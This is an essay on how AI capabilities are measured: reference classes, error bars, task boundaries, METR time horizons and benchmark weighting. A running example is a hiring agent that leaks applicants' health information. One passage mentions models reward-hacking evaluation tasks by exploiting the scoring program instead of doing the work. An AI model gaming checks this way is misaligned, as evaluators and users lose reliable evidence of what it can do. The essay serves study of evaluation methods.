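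Wesley Salmon proposed that the right class for an event is the broadest homogeneous class that contains it, where a class is homogeneous for an outcome if no division of it changes the outcome's probability. James Beebe adapted the idea to reliabilism, and Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, proved that his version fails. Any class with a success rate strictly between 0 and 1 can be divided into its successes and its failures, which have rates of 1 and 0, so it is not homogeneous. The only homogeneous classes are therefore those in which everything succeeds or everything fails, and every true belief counts as reliably formed. The proof still works if differences below a cut-off are ignored, as long as the cut-off is under 50 percentage points, because the rate in one of the two parts always differs from the original rate by at least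 50 points.

Salmon had anticipated this and allowed only divisions that we can make without referring to the outcome, a condition that Beebe left out. Dutant and Olsson reply that some divisions that meet this condition still cause trouble. Suppose Smith calls any tree with biggish leaves a maple. We can pick out the cases where she is near maples without referring to whether her belief is true. She is usually right in those cases, but being near maples doesn't make her better at identifying trees. Similarly, a program that checks emails for leaks and approves all of them is right every time on a night when no file mentions health. Under Salmon's rule, it would get a perfect score for that night, which correctly forecasts its results but is useless for assessing the program.

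Conee and Feldman object to sorting cases by ordinary categories, such as "careful perception", because too many categories apply at once. Smith's belief, for example, comes from a visual process, a tree-identifying process and an indoor process. Ordinary categories are also too broad. A hasty glance is enough to justify believing that there is a tree in the garden, but not a belief about how many leaves it has. Similarly, "summarising" is too broad a category if a model summarises news articles well and medical files badly.

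Mark Heller held that the right class varies with the context, so it is a mistake to look for a fixed principle. Conee and Feldman doubt that context always narrows the choice to one class. That is a serious objection to a theory of justification, which has to give a verdict on every belief. It matters less to an evaluator, who is usually helping somebody make a particular decision. An employer deciding whether a human should review emails that draw on medical files needs the 30% figure. An employer estimating next year's compensation bill can use the 3% figure if they expect a similar mix of applicants. The greater danger is that the person choosing the class has an interest in the result, as a supplier does when it uses tool calls as the denominator. The person making the decision should choose the class, and do so before seeing the scores.

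Roth and Tolbert offer a partial remedy for people who make many predictions. Suppose two statistical models estimate each email's chance of leaking. Both are right on average in every class checked so far, but for the same thousand emails one predicts 30% and the other 5%. An engineer can treat those emails as a new class and count the leaks. If 280 leaked, the second model was wrong about them and she can correct it. By repeating this, she can remove any large disagreement that affects many cases. The method can't help with Alfred, who is a single person, and it works only after someone has chosen which outcome to predict and for which population.

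### What it is for a model to have a capability

Claims about what a model *can* do also depend on a class of cases. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as a behaviour whose average score, over a distribution of queries and a distribution of prompts, stays significantly above some baseline, even after small changes of wording. With a baseline of 50%, model A from the table has the capability if most queries are easy (84%) but lacks it if most are hard (39%). *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern over "slices", groups of test items with similar conditions. This definition rightly stops evaluators from reading much into a single failure, which may be due to bad luck or an ambiguous question, but someone still has to choose which conditions define a slice.

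Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) gives the most careful account. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Success alone isn't enough, as their example of Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries, shows. He may get every vase right because he has memorised them, or because the forgeries on the table happen to be the ones in poor condition. A model told to answer 57 to everything will likewise be right about 23 + 34 without doing any addition. Failure doesn't prove inability either, since Kevin may be working in bad light.

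Their definition applies to an act type, which they write as φ. A model can φ if and only if there is some set of background conditions, such as a prompt and a method of sampling its text, under which the model reliably succeeds in φ-ing, across queries, if its output is best explained as directed at φ-ing. To test whether an output is directed at φ-ing, they suggest checking its behaviour. The output should change when the evaluator changes something relevant to φ, and stay the same when she changes something irrelevant. A model that is really adding will give a new answer when 23 becomes 24, but not when "plus" replaces the plus sign. The evaluator discards the outputs that fail this test and calculates the success rate on the rest.

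The evaluator can't take any of these steps until she has fixed φ. Harding and Sharadin accept this, and their procedure begins by choosing an "operationalisation construct", which determines the queries and what counts as success. Suppose she edits the medical notes in the applicants' files and reruns the hiring agent, and only the twelve faulty emails change. If φ is "notifying an applicant of the result", the notes are irrelevant, so those twelve emails don't count as attempts. She discards them, and the agent succeeds in all 388 remaining attempts. If φ is "explaining a result by comparing candidates", the notes may well be relevant, and the same twelve emails could be the only ones that count as attempts. Harding and Sharadin warn evaluators to be wary when a model "tries" on only a narrow range of queries, but discarding 12 emails out of 400 would be unlikely to raise suspicion.

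Their account does explain why training a model to refuse harmful requests usually leaves its capabilities intact. The model tries less often, but when it does try, it succeeds as often as before. The account also distinguishes general capabilities from those specific to a deployment. If Kevin has memorised every vase his auctioneer will ever show him, he can detect forgeries in that job but not in general. Conversely, a model behind a perfect content filter keeps its general ability to disclose medical notes, while the product lacks it. An auditor therefore has to specify whether she is testing the model or the product.

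Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the test has limits. It can't separate two capabilities that would produce the same behaviour in all conditions. In translation, any change to the text may be relevant, so there may be no irrelevant changes to try. And if training stopped a model from ever trying to write hate speech, whatever the prompt, we would probably say that it had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried.

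Other accounts divide a capability into parts. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) describes a model from educational testing in which a test-taker either has or lacks each of several skills. For example, 3 + 4 − 1 requires addition and subtraction, so someone with both skills gets it right unless she slips, and someone who lacks either gets it right only by guessing. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) measures a model's success at one step of a job when the model does the earlier steps itself, when it is given correct results for them, and when it is given wrong ones. The hiring agent might rank applicants well in 60% of cases from its own summaries of their files, in 90% from accurate summaries and in 20% from corrupted ones. Each of these rates could be called its "ability to rank applicants", so an evaluator should report which one she measured.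 Both accounts require someone to decide in advance which skills or steps an item involves.

### Test items as the whole target or as a sample

After fixing the act type, an evaluator has to decide whether her test items are all the cases she cares about or a sample from a larger set. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The owner of an agent that will only ever send the same forty form letters can test all forty, so he wants benchmark accuracy. He wants generalized accuracy if the agent will write to new applicants.

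The estimated score may be the same for both, but the uncertainty isn't. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as random draws from an unseen "super-population" and splits the variance of a score into two parts. With n questions and K answers to each, the variance is

(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n

where x is the model's chance of success on a question, and σ² is the variance that comes from randomness in a single answer. The first part reflects which questions happened to be on the test, so it matters for generalized accuracy but not for benchmark accuracy. In Miller's illustration, the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes Var(x) 1/12 and E[σ²] 1/6. For a test of 100 questions, that gives these standard errors, in percentage points:

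| Answers per question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 2.9 |

Repeating the same questions can make the estimate of benchmark accuracy arbitrarily precise, but only adding more questions can bring the error on generalized accuracy below 2.9 points. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST's announcement, *New Report*, notes. A developer could truthfully report that its model beats a rival on a test without having good evidence that the model is better at questions of that kind.

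NIST also compares word problems about simple tables with questions about whether arguments are valid. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on each set. The models were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same table problem than at the same argument question, but their results varied more from one table problem to another. A user with a table problem would therefore gain less from asking again, and more from knowing which problems the models tend to get wrong.

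Miller's formula assumes that the questions are independent, but many tests contain clusters of related ones. A reading test may ask a dozen questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller corrects for this by adding a term that grows as scores within a cluster become more correlated. If the scores in each cluster are always identical, each cluster counts as a single observation. In results from Anthropic's models, the correction multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on DROP, a reading test, by 1.88 on MGSM, which sets the same maths problems in many languages, and by only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent questions, so DROP was about as informative as a test with a ninth as many questions, all independent.

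The hiring agent's emails could have the same problem. If we treat the 400 emails as independent trials, the 3% failure rate has a standard error of 0.85 points. But suppose the agent wrote them in 20 batches of 20, each from its own template, and all twelve leaks came from one bad template. Miller's correction raises the standard error to 2.9 points, which gives a 95% interval from −2.7% to 8.7%. A failure rate can't be negative, so this method doesn't work here. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals…* that error bars based on the central limit theorem, like these, suit tests with thousands of items but not small ones, and this test in effect has only twenty.

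The right clusters depend on the population the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about. Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals*, a summary of Miller's paper, recommends clustering by whatever the test's designers drew at random, such as the passage of text. MGSM has the same 250 problems in each of ten languages. An evaluator who wants to know how a model would do on new problems in those languages should cluster by problem, which gives 250 clusters. If the question is how the model would do in new languages, the sample is only ten languages, which probably weren't chosen at random.

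Evaluators can usually test a system built for one task on data held back from training, which is a sample from a population they can describe. Wang and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model has no such bounded set of inputs, and that the questions in capability tests often don't resemble the work people give these models. A test score's error bars don't account for this difference. An agent could score 97%, give or take a point, on multiple-choice questions about data protection and still leak health information in 30% of the emails it writes after reading a medical file.

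## Dividing work into tasks when measuring capability

An evaluator who wants to test the hiring agent on its actual work has to define the task herself, because a night of recruitment isn't already divided into questions the way a multiple-choice test is. She specifies an instruction, an environment, a starting state, a stopping point and a scoring rule, and another evaluator could have chosen any of these differently.

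### How an evaluator makes a task

The instruction determines how much of the work belongs to the task. "Fill the vacancy" includes ranking the applicants, while "notify the applicants of their results" leaves the ranking to somebody else.

The environment is the set of files and tools that the agent can reach. If the evaluator builds a safe copy of the employer's email system but leaves out the medical notes, the agent can't disclose them, so the test doesn't show whether it would disclose them in the real job. The starting state is whatever exists before the agent's first step. An agent that starts from a finished ranking can't make ranking errors, so it will usually look more reliable than one that starts from 400 unread applications.

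The stopping point matters most for slow or careful agents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, stops each run at a limit on time and tokens. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff then check whether the model had enough tokens to do the work. An agent that leaves reviewing its work until the end fails if it reaches the limit first, even if another hour would have been enough.

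The scoring rule determines which features of the result count. METR's tasks have success criteria that a program can check, but models sometimes "reward-hack", which means getting the score by exploiting the program instead of doing the work. People therefore review suspicious runs and re-score some. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 in January, it also changed or dropped some old tasks, generally because the description was confusing, the task was easy to reward-hack or the scoring program contained errors.

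METR also says that a task should be a coherent unit of work that nobody can trivially split into independent pieces, so 1,000 one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done 1,000 times. If a recruiter needs three minutes to summarise an application, summarising all 400 would take her 20 hours, but by METR's rule it is a three-minute task done 400 times. Ranking the applicants is closer to a single long task, because each applicant's place depends on the others. METR's own example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

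This rule makes sense because an agent that can do 400 short jobs may still be unable to keep track of one long one. But it leaves some cases open. For example, four recruiters could each rank 100 applicants and then merge their lists, and whether that split is "trivial" depends on how hard the lists are to merge.

### Scoring the outcome or the steps

Suppose the evaluator divides the hiring job into five steps: extracting the applicants' details, summarising them, ranking the applicants, drafting the emails and sending them. The agent does everything correctly except the drafting, where it puts health information into twelve emails. If she scores only the outcome, the agent gets 0. If she scores the steps, it gets four out of five, or 80%. If she then divides the ranking into three smaller steps, the same run scores six out of seven, or 86%.

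Scoring by steps shows an engineer what to repair, but it can penalise an agent for taking a good route that the evaluator didn't foresee, such as extracting and summarising in one operation. Scoring by outcome allows any route, including bad ones, so an agent that opens every applicant's medical notes at the wrong stage but discloses nothing still gets full marks. An employer who cares only about finished work should score the outcome, but a data protection officer has reason to score at least one step as well, because reading the notes may itself be unlawful.

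### Why long tasks fail more often

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. The agent then completes the task with probability pⁿ. With 99% reliability per step, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

If a system completes each step of a task with probability p, independently of the other steps, it completes all n steps with probability pⁿ. It succeeds half the time when pⁿ = ½, which gives a length of n = ln ½ ÷ ln p. When p is close to 1, this is roughly 0.69 ÷ (1 − p), so halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the length.

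| Reliability per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 2% | 17 |
| 98% | 13% | 34 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 61% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

A per-step reliability figure means little unless we know how large the steps are. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of completing each step of a 100-step task, independently of the others. Its chance of finishing the task is about 37%. If an evaluator splits every step into two equally difficult halves, the agent's reliability on each half is √0.99, or about 99.5%, but its chance of finishing all 200 steps is still 37%. Two suppliers could therefore advertise per-step reliabilities of 99% and 99.5% for the same agent.

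This arithmetic was central to a dispute about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) reported that small models scored close to zero on some tasks, including arithmetic, while models above a certain size did far better. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, 2023) argued that the scoring had produced many of these jumps. Under an exact-match rule, a model gets credit for a sum only if every digit is right, so if it gets each digit right with probability p, its score on five-digit answers is roughly p⁵. As p rises steadily from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the score goes from 3% to 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%.

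Schaeffer and his co-authors rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting how many edits each answer needed to become correct, and the improvement with model size became smooth. They also found that over 92% of the abilities people had called emergent on the BIG-Bench benchmark appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice grade.

Later work partly supported their claim. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by their training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level, even under scoring rules that gave partial credit. Schaeffer and another group of colleagues (2024) found that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast partly because a model can assign more probability to the right answer than before and still choose a wrong one whose probability rose even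 more.

The jump under all-or-nothing scoring can still be real for some people even if partial credit produces a smooth curve. A bank should want all-or-nothing scoring, because a payment with one wrong digit in the account number goes astray. A researcher forecasting what next year's models will do should want partial credit, because it shows progress while the all-or-nothing score is still near zero.

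### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring a task by how long it takes a person. Counting steps is a poor way to compare tasks, since one agent may do in a single command what another does in ten. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. For o3, one of the best models at the time, it was around 110 minutes.

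To estimate it, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an estimate. It then runs the model on each task several times and fits a logistic curve, which METR (2026) writes in a form equivalent to

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, the success rate is 50% whatever β is. If β = 1, the odds of failure double each time the task doubles in length, so the model succeeds 33% of the time at twice the horizon and 20% at four times.

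The horizon doesn't measure how long an agent works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also means little if task length barely affects success. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) fitted the same curve to other benchmarks, and excluded a benchmark from the main analysis if, for more than half the models, each doubling of task length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. The average on METR's original tasks was about 1.8.

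Horizons have grown very quickly. The newsletter Understanding AI gives 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, three hours for GPT-5 and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

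The individual figures are much less certain than the trend. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's twelve-hour figure, and explains that METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long they would take humans. By May, METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable with its existing tasks. The November update added much longer tasks.

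Some of the uncertainty comes from the fitted curve. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method that had inflated recent models' horizons, which lowered some of them by up to 20%. In the same analysis, METR altered Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better, because without failures on easy tasks the curve dropped more steeply and crossed 50% sooner. The choice of tasks can matter even more. Leaving out METR's public tasks reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of a handful of tasks on which it had done very well.

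Human time is also an imperfect unit. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people two minutes and those that take 30, so extending a time horizon from three minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours.

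In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined the timings of human attempts. METR averages only the successful attempts, and taking the failed ones into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the timings were all off in the same direction by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR's chart is therefore more reliable for judging how fast models are improving than for judging whether a particular model can do a day's work.

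### A constant risk of failure

Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He supposed that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its chance of getting through a task of length t is then

S(t) = exp(−λt)

where λ is the hazard rate, the risk of failure per unit of time. This is pⁿ again, with the steps made very small. If a task has r steps per hour, each with reliability p, the chance of success after t hours is p^(rt), which equals exp(−λt) when λ = −r ln p. The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive element: h = ln 2 ÷ λ, and success halves with every further h.

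Ord's model is attractive to anyone worried about arbitrary units because its forecasts don't depend on where one task ends and another begins. Because exp(−λ(a + b)) = exp(−λa) × exp(−λb), we have S(a + b) = S(a)S(b), and no other type of declining curve has this property. Take an agent with a two-hour horizon. Under Ord's model, it has a 71% chance of completing a one-hour task, so it has a 50% chance of completing two in a row, the same as for one two-hour task. Under the logistic curve with β = 1, it has a 67% chance on a one-hour task and a 44% chance on two in a row, but a 50% chance on a two-hour task. An evaluator who uses the logistic curve therefore gets a different forecast for the same two hours of work depending on whether she counts it as one task or two.

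The two curves are close for short tasks and far apart for long ones.

| Length of task | Constant hazard | Logistic with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the horizon | 84% | 80% |
| Half the horizon | 71% | 67% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 33% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% |

METR compared several curves by fitting each one to data that left out a family of similar tasks, then using it to predict the results on that family. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model predicted best. METR's usual logistic curve did about as well as a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to rise or fall during a task. Ord's model is the special case of the Weibull curve in which the hazard is constant. METR didn't test that case separately, so the comparison doesn't show whether Ord's model predicts worse than the other curves, or by how much.

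Opus 4.6 provides a rough check of Ord's constant-hazard model. If its hazard were constant, a 50% horizon of twelve hours would imply an 80% horizon of just under four hours. METR's logistic fit puts the 80% horizon at little more than one hour, which suggests that the success rate drops early and then declines slowly as tasks get longer. But for recent models, other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Changes that large in both horizons would bring their ratio for Opus 4.6 close to the one Ord's model predicts.

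One reason to expect the constant-hazard model to fail is that an agent can recover from mistakes, and an early mistake leaves more time for recovery. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of making a mistake in each hour. It completes two separate one-hour tasks 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). If the two hours form a single task, and the agent uses the second hour to find and repair half of the first hour's mistakes, it succeeds 72% of the time (0.9 × 0.8). Joining the tasks changes the predicted success rate, so S(a + b) no longer equals S(a)S(b). Ord noticed that people's success in the same data fell more slowly than a constant hazard predicts, and suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes.

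Failures on the same task are also correlated. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, at a time when it put the model's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually runs a model six times on each task. If GPT-5 had had a 50% chance of success on every run, all six results would have matched on about 3% of tasks, not two thirds. The 50% figure mostly reflected which tasks GPT-5 could do, and trying again wouldn't have helped with the third it always failed.

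Correlation of this kind can make a constant hazard look like a logistic curve. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour for some agent and the other half have a half-life of ten hours. The agent succeeds 50% of the time on tasks of 2.6 hours. At twice that length it succeeds 36% of the time, rather than the 25% that a single constant hazard would give, because nearly all its successes come from the easier half. If hazard rates across tasks follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/h, averaging exp(−λt) over them gives exactly 1/(1 + t/h), the logistic curve with β = 1. Ord's model could therefore hold for every task without fitting the whole set.

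An evaluator can't use the overall curve to distinguish between these explanations. She can learn more by running the same task repeatedly and checking in the log whether the agent found its own mistakes.

### What a single success rate hides

Developers now publish success rates for AI agents doing their own staff's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers the coding agents its researchers use. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimated how long each assignment would take a person and how often the agents finished without human help.

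| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures decline more slowly than a constant hazard predicts. The tasks in the second row are about twice as long as those in the first, so Ord's model would square the first row's success rate, giving 5% in March and 21% in October. The logistic curve with β = 1 gives 13% and 30%, which is right for March but still too low for October. But researchers choose what to delegate, so this isn't a fair test of either model. If they hand over only the long jobs that look easy for an agent, the success rate on long jobs will be higher than on a random sample.

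The 46% also combines different kinds of work. Between August and mid-October, OpenAI put the agents' success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs (watching for problems while a new model trains) and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. If these were the only two kinds of work, and the rates held for tasks of two to four hours, an overall rate of 46% would mean that about 39% of the tasks were monitoring. Raising that share to 70% would lift the overall rate to 63%, even if the agents had not improved. A manager deciding whether to let an agent work alone on the model-serving code needs the 25% rate for that work rather than the overall rate.

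OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they assign, so the rise since March isn't due purely to capability. A shift between these two kinds of work can't explain all of the rise, since 23% is lower than the later rate for either kind. Something else must have changed, such as the agents' ability or the difficulty of the tasks.

The condition "without human help" also affects how work is divided into tasks. If a researcher corrects an agent halfway through and it then finishes, an evaluator could record one failure, one success with assistance, or two shorter tasks of which the agent completed the second. According to the newsletter The Rundown AI, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours in OpenAI's September report had required human intervention. The report's success charts also left out uncertain outcomes. If 40 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20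 are unclear, the published rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

Claims about the speed of progress also depend on the unit. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. The main evidence was an index of many benchmarks, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

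"Twice as fast" here means twice as many points on the index per year. Other measures can give different factors, as the earlier table of step reliability shows. If an agent's reliability per step goes from 96% to 98% in one year and to 99% in the next, progress halves when measured by error rate, which falls by two percentage points and then by one, but doubles when measured by the length of task the agent can complete half the time, which rises by 17 steps and then by 35. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally, progress is steady. METR's finding is good evidence that something sped up at Anthropic, because the same index grew faster than before, but the factor of two is specific to that index. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how well the result applies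 to more complex work.

### Work without clear boundaries

METR emphasises that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. They are self-contained, and the people timed on them start with no knowledge of the project. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who has worked on the project for years might need 20 minutes, so a task's length depends on who would otherwise do it.

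Agents do worse when task boundaries are looser. METR (2025) ran an agent on a small set of real software tasks and found that its code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed manual review. Both methods score the outcome, but a reviewer can reject code for faults the tests don't cover, such as poor documentation. The success rate on these tasks could be high or close to zero depending on which method the evaluator used.

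Models have improved greatly since this evidence was gathered, but the gap between clean and messy work persists. METR's November 2026 update included tasks that call for judgment, two of which are described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The same month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group. None of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met its standard for an employee.

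One explanation is that developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a program can check success quickly. Another is that messy tasks have stricter or less predictable scoring, so a model might do equally good work on both kinds and still fail the messy ones more often. To tell these explanations apart, an evaluator could have the same reviewers judge human and AI work without knowing which is which. If the reviewers also rejected most of the human work, the scoring standard would partly explain the low scores.

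Some work can't be turned into a well-defined task without leaving out what the customer wanted. An evaluator can check by morning whether the hiring agent sent 400 emails with the right results and no medical details. But it may take a year to find out whether the agent ranked the best candidate first, and even then the employer will have seen only one of the 400 applicants do the job.

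## Counting and weighting distinct tasks

Most published comparisons of AI models combine the results of many tasks into one score. Whoever calculates the score has to decide which tasks are distinct and how much each one counts.

Suppose model A scores 80 in mathematics and 50 in law, while model B scores 60 and 75. On average, B leads by 67.5 to 65. The evaluator then splits mathematics into algebra and geometry, and each model scores the same in both as it did in mathematics. A now leads by 70 to 65, although neither model has changed.

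The split raised the weight of mathematics from a half to two thirds. If mathematics has weight w and law has the rest, A leads by 20w − 25(1 − w) points. This lead is zero when w = 5/9, so A wins if mathematics counts for more than about 56% of the score, and B wins if it counts for less.

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) notes that the plain average is the default in several well-known language benchmarks, including GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU. A plain average also gives developers a reason to train for whatever the evaluator has divided into the most tasks. Three extra points in mathematics would raise a model's average by 1.5 points before the split and 2 after it.

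*BenchScope* (2026) found this kind of double counting in a suite of six benchmarks. Two of them, BBH and MMLU-Pro, ranked models in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.96), so the average in effect counted one result twice. Without MMLU-Pro, the leading model fell to fourth. When the six benchmarks were weighted at random, the leader changed in 38% of 10,000 trials, and 23 different models came first at least once. The original leader ranked 441st of 4,576 models on MATH, one of the six. The overall ranking was much steadier than the top place, so the choice of weights matters more to a customer who wants the best model than to a researcher comparing strong models with weak ones.

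An evaluator can't tell from the number of tasks how much they duplicate one another. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) re-ranked 16 AI systems using only a few tasks from each of many benchmarks. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with the full ranking for the WideSearch benchmark, but only 0.75 for CyberGym.

### Diversity against stability

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares a multi-task benchmark to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Some benchmarks average each model's scores across tasks. Others use only each task's ranking of the models, and usually order the models by win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins.

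Adding a model to a comparison can change how win rates rank the existing models, even when their order on every task stays the same. In one of Zhang and Hardt's examples, three models compete on nine tasks. The first and second win ten comparisons each, and the third wins seven. A fourth model then joins without changing the order of the original three on any task, but the second model now has 19 wins and the first has 16, which breaks their tie. (The paper gives 17 instead of 16, a slip that doesn't affect the order.) Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining rankings of three or more candidates can always produce a consistent order, respect unanimous preferences, prevent any one voter from deciding everything, and compare two candidates without regard to a third.

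Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to averages of scores, so Zhang and Hardt tested averages differently. They replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones. The models stay in the same order on that task, but the gaps between their scores shrink, which has the same effect as lowering the task's weight. If somebody randomised a quarter of the law answer key, B's lead in law would shrink from 25 points to about 19, and A would win overall.

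They measured a benchmark's diversity by how much its tasks disagree about the ranking:

W = 1 − 12Σ / (n²(m³ − m))

Here n is the number of tasks and m the number of models. Each model has a total, which is the sum of its ranks across the tasks, and Σ is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. W is 0 if all the tasks give the same ranking. Mathematics and law rank A and B in opposite orders, so W is 1. Splitting mathematics into two tasks lowers W to 0.89, and splitting it into ten lowers W to 0.33, even though the test covers the same material.

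The more diverse benchmarks were less stable. On OpenLLM, with a diversity of 0.82, the right mixture of random answers could move one of the 100 models by about 85 places. On SuperGLUE, with a diversity of 0.13, the largest move was nine places out of 28 models. The correlation between diversity and instability was 0.96 or 0.77 across the benchmarks that average scores, depending on how Zhang and Hardt measured changes in the ranking, and 0.61 or 0.50 across those that use win rates. Their charts also include extreme artificial benchmarks, such as a single task copied a hundred times, which probably strengthen the pattern.

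The instability figures are worst cases, because Zhang and Hardt searched for the most disruptive mixture and allowed up to 99% of a task's answers to be random. Such changes, which they call irrelevant, would matter to a law firm that cares *how much* better B is at law. If models have different strengths, the top-ranked model should depend on what the user needs, and a ranking that never changed would obscure this.

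*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives a more hopeful result for benchmarks that combine several measures, such as accuracy, speed and length of output. On formal logic questions, GPT-4 did better than Qwen1.5 on two of these three measures, Qwen1.5 did better than GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4 on two, so a majority vote went round in a circle. Circles can't occur if the models can be put in an order where the scores on every measure have a single peak and fall away on either side of it. This condition held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures examined. It prevents circles, but it doesn't stop duplicate tasks from changing the result. If model A does better at mathematics and model B at law, the vote is tied, but splitting mathematics into algebra and geometry gives A a two-to-one majority if it does better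 at both.

### Weights that resist duplicates

Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, propose making similar tasks share their weight. The designer chooses a measure of similarity and represents each task as a point, with similar tasks close together. She then draws a ball of radius r around each point. She spreads weight evenly over the region the balls cover, and splits the weight at each location equally among the tasks whose balls contain it.

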